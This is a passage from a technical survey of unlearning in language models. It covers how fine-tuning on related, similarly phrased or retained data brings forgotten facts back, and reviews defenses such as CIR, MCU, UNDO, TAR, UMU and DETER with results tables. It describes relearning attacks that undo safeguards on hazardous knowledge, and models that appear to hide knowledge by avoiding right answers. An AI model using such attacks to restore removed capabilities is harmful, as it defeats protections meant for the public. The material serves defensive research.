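Guo and colleagues use the term "cover layers" for layers that unlearning changes to mask facts stored elsewhere. Their method, KUnBR, starts with ordinary gradient difference, then finds the blocks of layers where the forget set produces the largest gradients. It places each block in a copy of the original model and freezes the other layers. Further training with gradient difference has to change that block, because no other layer can change to mask its contents. KUnBR then puts the block back into the unlearned model.

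On Years with Llama, both KUnBR and ordinary gradient difference lowered accuracy to 25.9 percent. Retraining raised it to 36.0 percent with KUnBR and 68.3 percent with gradient difference. The same loss can therefore give very different results depending on which weights can change. On MMLU, KUnBR pushed accuracy down to 16.5 percent, well below chance. This suggests the model was avoiding right answers, which would reveal information about them.

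*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) argues that unlearned facts return after retraining because unlearning damaged shared knowledge. In its example, the update that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearns Madrid as the capital of Spain, 84 percent as strongly. Retraining on other facts repairs what the Paris and Madrid facts have in common, which also restores the Paris fact. In 50 unlearning runs, retraining reversed only the forgetting that occurred after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 percent.

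Sondej and Yang argue that this explains Deeb and Roger's result, since the earlier test allowed 5 percent damage. But the 5 percent limit applied to accuracy and the 0.1 percent limit applies to the loss, so the two are not directly comparable. It is also hard to unlearn much within the 0.1 percent limit. When Sondej and Yang held existing methods to it, none lowered accuracy on the forget set by more than one percentage point. Their own method, CIR, removes directions common to many texts from the activations and gradients before each update, so that the update targets what is specific to the fact.

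In May 2026, Xiao, Xu and colleagues, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, added a more detailed account. They split activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Gradient ascent mostly changed the few dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that $T_r$ retraining steps reverse along component $k$ is about

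$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. If retraining has reversed 95 percent of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components before computing the forget loss, which moves the training pressure onto the others.

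They combined MCU with CIR and with MLP Breaking, a loss that pushes the feed-forward layers' outputs away from their original directions. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in percent. The corrected recovery subtracts 25 points for guessing and uses the original model's accuracy before retraining, so it may be slightly too high.

| Method | Years, unlearned | Years, retrained | Corrected recovery | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Corrected recovery |
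|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | – | – | 57.6 | – | – |
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 91% | 28.7 | 54.6 | 91% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 61% | 27.3 | 55.8 | 94% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 33% | 20.2 | 37.2 | 37% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9 | 30.9 | 14% | 25.9 | 31.6 | 20% |

Without the correction, the full combination would have a recovery rate of 45 percent on Years and look much less successful than it is. The combination also did little damage elsewhere. The MMLU score fell from 65.1 to 63.8 percent, compared with 56.8 percent after RMU.

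Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to RMU alone lowered accuracy after retraining from 64.3 to 54.9 percent on Years, but only from 54.6 to 53.9 percent on cybersecurity. MCU's effect also depends on how many components it removes. On biology questions, accuracy after retraining was 29.7 percent without MCU. Adding MCU to the same method raised it to 36.7 percent, a worse result, when two components were removed, but lowered it to between 24 and 27 percent when four or more were removed.

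CIR and MCU did best here with losses on internal activations, which differ from SFT on replacement answers. Sondej and Yang also tried CIR with losses on the model's output. The best of these strongly prevented the model from recalling the forgotten answers, but it could still recognize them in multiple-choice questions. Losses on the activations suppressed both recall and recognition.

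## How later fine-tuning brings unlearned facts back

People who download an open model often fine-tune it, and some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models as a service. Unlearning therefore has to withstand training by people who may have no interest in the forgotten facts. In Deeb and Roger's test, the attacker retrained the model on part of the forget set. Training on text that is much less related to the forgotten facts can also undo unlearning.

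In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained small models to forget everything outside one field, such as medicine. Harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks then almost never succeeded. Fine-tuning the models on 400 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset raised the success rate to about 40 percent.

### Recovery from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on text that could not by itself supply the missing answers. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then trained it on questions about the same authors, leaving out every question that mentioned a chosen book. When asked to complete a list of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's books, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law", but after the extra training it gave the right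 title, "Le Petit Sultan". This retraining recovered more than 70 percent of the missing keywords when unlearning had been brief, but fewer when it had run longer.

The team also applied Eldan and Russinovich's replacement labels to a Llama 2 model trained on the Harry Potter books. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After fine-tuning on passages that contained neither "Hermione" nor "Granger", it again answered "Hermione Granger".

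A toy experiment suggests that unlearning can lower the probability of two names without breaking the association between them, so later fine-tuning on one can bring back the other. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to memorize lists of first names containing "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced that pair. Next they fine-tuned it on the same lists, each cut off just after "Anthony". This also raised the probability of "Mark" after "Anthony", although "Mark" was never a training target. When the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, 17 training steps restored it in all 100 test prompts. With three appearances the rate was 23 percent, and with one it was zero.

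The choice of fine-tuning text mattered a good deal:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Prompts in which the pair returned |
|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| Women's names in English | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No fine-tuning | 0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that more closely related text is better at bringing unlearned facts back. But the Japanese text contained the crucial name and did no better than gibberish, while the women's names resembled the forgotten lists only in form.

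### Sentence form or topic?

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the later fine-tuning text matters more than its topic. In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, text on the forgotten topic had restored the most knowledge, but the datasets differed in size, so models trained for more steps on some than on others. When Yoon's team used the same number of steps for every dataset and recorded the best result reached during training, most of the difference disappeared. In models that had unlearned Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry.

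For a controlled comparison, they made Llama 2 7B forget ten TOFU authors and tested it on questions that ask for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember. The team measured the similarity of two sentences as

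$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the same-author set and 0.45 for the same-form set.

| Fine-tuning steps | Names recovered, same authors | Names recovered, same form |
|---|---|---|
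| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

There were only about ten test questions, so each name changes the rate by about ten percentage points. The control is stronger evidence than the exact rates, because a model trained without the ten authors recovered no names from either set, so the names must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

The comparison doesn't fully separate form from the direction of recall. The same-author questions go from the name to a detail, while the test goes from details to the name. Given the reversal curse, you would expect little transfer even if topic mattered.

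A second experiment used ten questions about Harry Potter whose answers the model had learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on prose about the series restored little, even though the prose contained full or partial answers to five of the questions. Fine-tuning on similarly worded questions and answers about Frodo Baggins, Sherlock Holmes and other characters restored much more, sometimes returning scores to their original level or higher. The experiment avoids the problem of direction, but it compares prose with questions and answers, so some of the gain may come from practice at answering questions.

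Yoon and colleagues explain the effect by dividing each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword (the name). Almost all the forgotten answers share the template, so gradient ascent suppresses it more than the names. When they added the template to the prompt, the unlearned model gave the right name about 90 percent of the time. Fine-tuning on similar questions restores the template, and the model then produces the name again.

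Refusal-tuned models recovered fastest, regaining nearly all the names within a few steps. This fits Huang and colleagues' prediction that behavior learned from repetitive answers is easy to reverse. Facts can also return when the later training data differs in form from the unlearning data. Deeb and Roger unlearned facts using plain sentences and brought them back by training on multiple-choice questions.

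Yoon's remedy is to paraphrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased set, fine-tuning on the same-form questions recovered no names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. Its answers about retained authors had an overlap of 0.41 with the right answers, compared with 0.10 without paraphrasing. But 0.41 is still a poor score for authors the model was supposed to remember, so general damage to the model may explain some of its resistance to relearning.

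### Recovery from retained data alone

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found an even simpler way to reverse unlearning in image classifiers, which is to fine-tune on the retained images alone. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the forgotten training images to about 50 percent, and this fine-tuning raised it to nearly 100 percent for many unlearning methods. A classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50 percent accuracy on them.

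Yoon's same-form questions are a close parallel in language models, because they came from TOFU's retain set and a retrained model recovered nothing from them. A developer could therefore undo unlearning by continuing to train on approved data. The size of the effect may differ between classifiers and language models, because a classifier only has to choose among fixed labels, while a language model has to produce a name token by token.

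Siddiqui and colleagues could predict a classifier's resistance to relearning from the distance between its original and unlearned weights and from their linear mode connectivity, which is whether the model keeps working well along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. If unlearning leaves the weights close to where they started, later training may not have to change them much to restore the old behavior.

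### Distilling into fresh or damaged weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearned knowledge returns because of the model's starting weights. They pretrained one 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's next-token probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero.

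The two models now behaved almost identically, but when the team fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than its teacher. A randomly initialized student trained to match the same teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. The pattern was the same when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division.

This result is a problem for the usual definition of approximate unlearning, because a model can behave exactly like one retrained without the forget set and still retain much of the knowledge it was meant to lose. The result also shows a limit of the prompted teachers used for Harry Potter, since their students started from the original weights.

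A developer has no ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues made teachers by applying ordinary unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU or training toward uniform predictions) to the original model. With all three methods, students initialized with random weights resisted relearning better than their teachers did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The teacher's quality still mattered. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher's student was less resistant than the others, and that teacher had kept only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80 percent for the best teacher.

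Training a student from random weights is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's initial weights to

$$\theta_{\mathrm{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ controls the amount of damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.20 with a noise value of 0.30 becomes $0.10 + 0.015 = 0.115$. At these settings most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. Greater damage gives more resistance but takes longer to repair.

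At its strongest setting, UNDO produced models that resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It needs labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. If the same proportion of computation held for Olmo 3, which cost 2.75 million dollars to train, UNDO would cost roughly 1.7 to 2.2 million. That is far too much to spend on a single deletion request, but developers often distill large models into smaller ones anyway, and unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost.

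### Flattening the loss and rehearsing attacks

Cheaper defenses keep the existing weights and try to make the forgetting more stable. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights at which the forget loss stays low even after a small change:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le r} L_f(\theta + \delta)$$

The inner step finds the most damaging change $\delta$ within a radius $r$, and the outer step trains against it. But an attacker's fine-tuning takes many steps, which may add up to a change well outside that radius.

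*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) notes that a few steps of fine-tuning can remove existing refusal and unlearning safeguards. It introduces another approach, called TAR, which simulates this kind of attack during training and adjusts the model so that the forgotten material stays suppressed afterwards.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, point out a flaw in how such methods protect useful abilities. The methods check those abilities before the simulated fine-tuning, so a model that barely responds to any training could pass. Such a model would also do well on a relearning test, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted to teach it a new task.

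### Giving the reference model the same update

Their method, Update-Matched Unlearning (UMU), dates from October 2026 and starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. Each round has three steps:

1. Copy the current model and train a temporary LoRA on the forgotten answers, recording the change in the weights after 5, 10 and 20 steps.
2. Apply each recorded change to the model being defended and to a frozen reference, which is the unlearned model before any defense training.
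3. Train a second LoRA, the defense, so that the updated model still fails on the forget set but matches the updated reference on the retain set.

After 100 such updates, the team fine-tunes each of the last five versions briefly on news classification and releases the one that learns best.

Write $\theta_0$ for the reference weights, $\theta_\phi$ for the defended weights and $\Delta_k$ for the change recorded after $k$ steps. The objective is

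$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}}\Big[L_f(\theta_\phi+\Delta_k) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0+\Delta_k}\,\|\,p_{\theta_\phi+\Delta_k}\big)\Big]$$

with $\mathcal{K} = \{5, 10, 20\}$. The forget loss $L_f$ comes from the original unlearning method.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer to a retained question from 0.6 to 0.8. If the reference model has not received the same update, the KL divergence from the defended model to it is 0.10. The gradient with respect to the logits is again prediction minus target, $(0.8, 0.2) - (0.6, 0.4) = (0.2, -0.2)$, so the defense is trained to reverse a useful improvement. If the reference has received the update, it also gives 0.8, so the divergence and the gradient are zero. The forget loss still penalizes any forgotten answer that the update restores.

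Li and colleagues tested UMU on TOFU and on FaithUn, a benchmark of facts about real people that models learned in pretraining. They retrained the released models on 10 or 30 percent of the forget set and tested them on the remaining facts. They separately fine-tuned the models on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU. The first four columns of figures show percentage overlap with the reference answers, and the last shows accuracy after fine-tuning on news classification.

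| Method | Forgotten answers at release | After retraining on 10% | After ordinary instructions | Retained answers at release | News task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 19.3 | 45.4 | 21.0 | 89.4 | 82.0 |
| Gradient difference, UMU | 18.5 | 25.0 | 19.1 | 92.9 | 85.2 |
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 | 20.3 | 93.7 | 79.7 |
| RMU, UMU | 13.7 | 52.3 | 15.4 | 93.6 | 84.0 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 87.3 | 83.5 |
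| NPO, SAM | 19.6 | 22.6 | 19.3 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| NPO, UMU | 17.7 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 89.6 | 86.1 |

Li and colleagues report two different averages for the reduction in relearning. The 28.8 points in their introduction are for retraining on 10 percent of the forget set, while the 30.4 points in their abstract average the 10 and 30 percent tests. Both leave out NPO, although the abstract mentions all four unlearning methods. Including NPO lowers the 30.4-point average to about 23.5, because NPO models relearned little even without UMU. Plain NPO resisted retraining better than gradient difference with UMU. On FaithUn, though, NPO with Llama cut accuracy on retained facts from 89 to 56 percent, so some of its resistance there may come from damage to the model.

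Adding SAM to NPO increased relearning in all twelve comparisons, which cover three relearning tests for each pairing of benchmark and model. The developers of a competing method ran these comparisons, so the results are weak evidence against SAM in general.

The average gain of 3.5 points in learning new tasks is for news classification only, and the team also used that task to choose which version to release. But accuracy also rose on sentiment, paraphrase and mathematics tasks that the team didn't use to make that choice.

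Separate trials support the main idea. With gradient difference on TOFU, a version of UMU whose reference did not receive the update resisted relearning slightly better than the full method (23.9 compared with 25.0, where lower is better). It would have ranked first on a relearning test alone, but it reached only 78.9 percent on the news task, below the undefended model's 82.0 percent. Updating the reference without choosing the best learner gave 82.4 percent on that task, so most of the full method's improvement over the undefended model came from the final selection.

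UMU seems to make models avoid the right answers more durably, which helps against casual fine-tuning but doesn't remove the facts. On FaithUn, every unlearned model scored zero on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten facts, although the benchmark counts anything up to 33 percent as forgotten. Scores that far below chance suggest that the models were avoiding the right options. After retraining on 10 percent of the forget set, models with UMU still scored only 5 to 16 percent. On TOFU, the team did not run the same attacks on a retrained model, so it's unclear how much of the overlap comes from easily guessed wording.

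UMU takes little compute. With NPO on TOFU, it runs in 0.55 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 0.15 hours for SAM. It simulates only LoRA attacks, but it also reduced relearning when attackers trained all the weights. The team tested this only with Llama on TOFU.

### Acting before or during pretraining

Developers can also filter documents about a subject out of the pretraining data, so there is less to bring back later. But filters always miss some relevant material, and someone can still teach the model the subject afterwards.

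*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combines filtering with unlearning during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of 113 million to 1 billion parameters on educational web pages, using medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. They ranked the pages by medical content with a classifier and removed the top pages, which made up 20 percent of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages.

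They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and counted how many tokens it needed to match a model pretrained without filtering at predicting such papers. The table shows the results for the largest model. Losses are relative to the unfiltered model, so a positive number means worse performance.

| Method | General text, loss | Biology questions, loss | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
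| Filtering documents | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Bringing the facts back took about 20 times as much fine-tuning after DETER as after document filtering, up from 3 times in the smallest model. Applying RMU after pretraining added little resistance at any model size. Gradient ascent also worked better than six alternative forget losses, including distillation from a smaller model. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary pretraining keeps supporting useful predictions while gradient ascent works against medical ones. When gradient ascent is applied after pretraining, the only such support comes from a retain loss on a small sample.

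Two million tokens is still a small amount, only 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data and a tenth of what Slocum and colleagues used to implant a single false claim. The measure is also a poor test of medical knowledge. A filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens to catch up, which is hardly enough text to teach medicine, so much of the improvement probably comes from getting used to how the papers are written. On medical exam questions, the DETER model still did worse than the filtered model at the end of the attack, though by then it matched the model trained on filtered tokens. The team pretrained each model only once, and nobody knows whether the advantage continues to grow beyond 1 billion parameters.

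The extra steps add little to pretraining, but the developer has to choose the subject and classify the whole corpus before training begins. That may be practical for weapons knowledge, where the extra resistance is useful because an attacker can find other texts to train on. For a private person's details, filtering could be enough, since an attacker may have no other source to train on. But requests to delete such details usually come after pretraining, when filtering can help only the next model.
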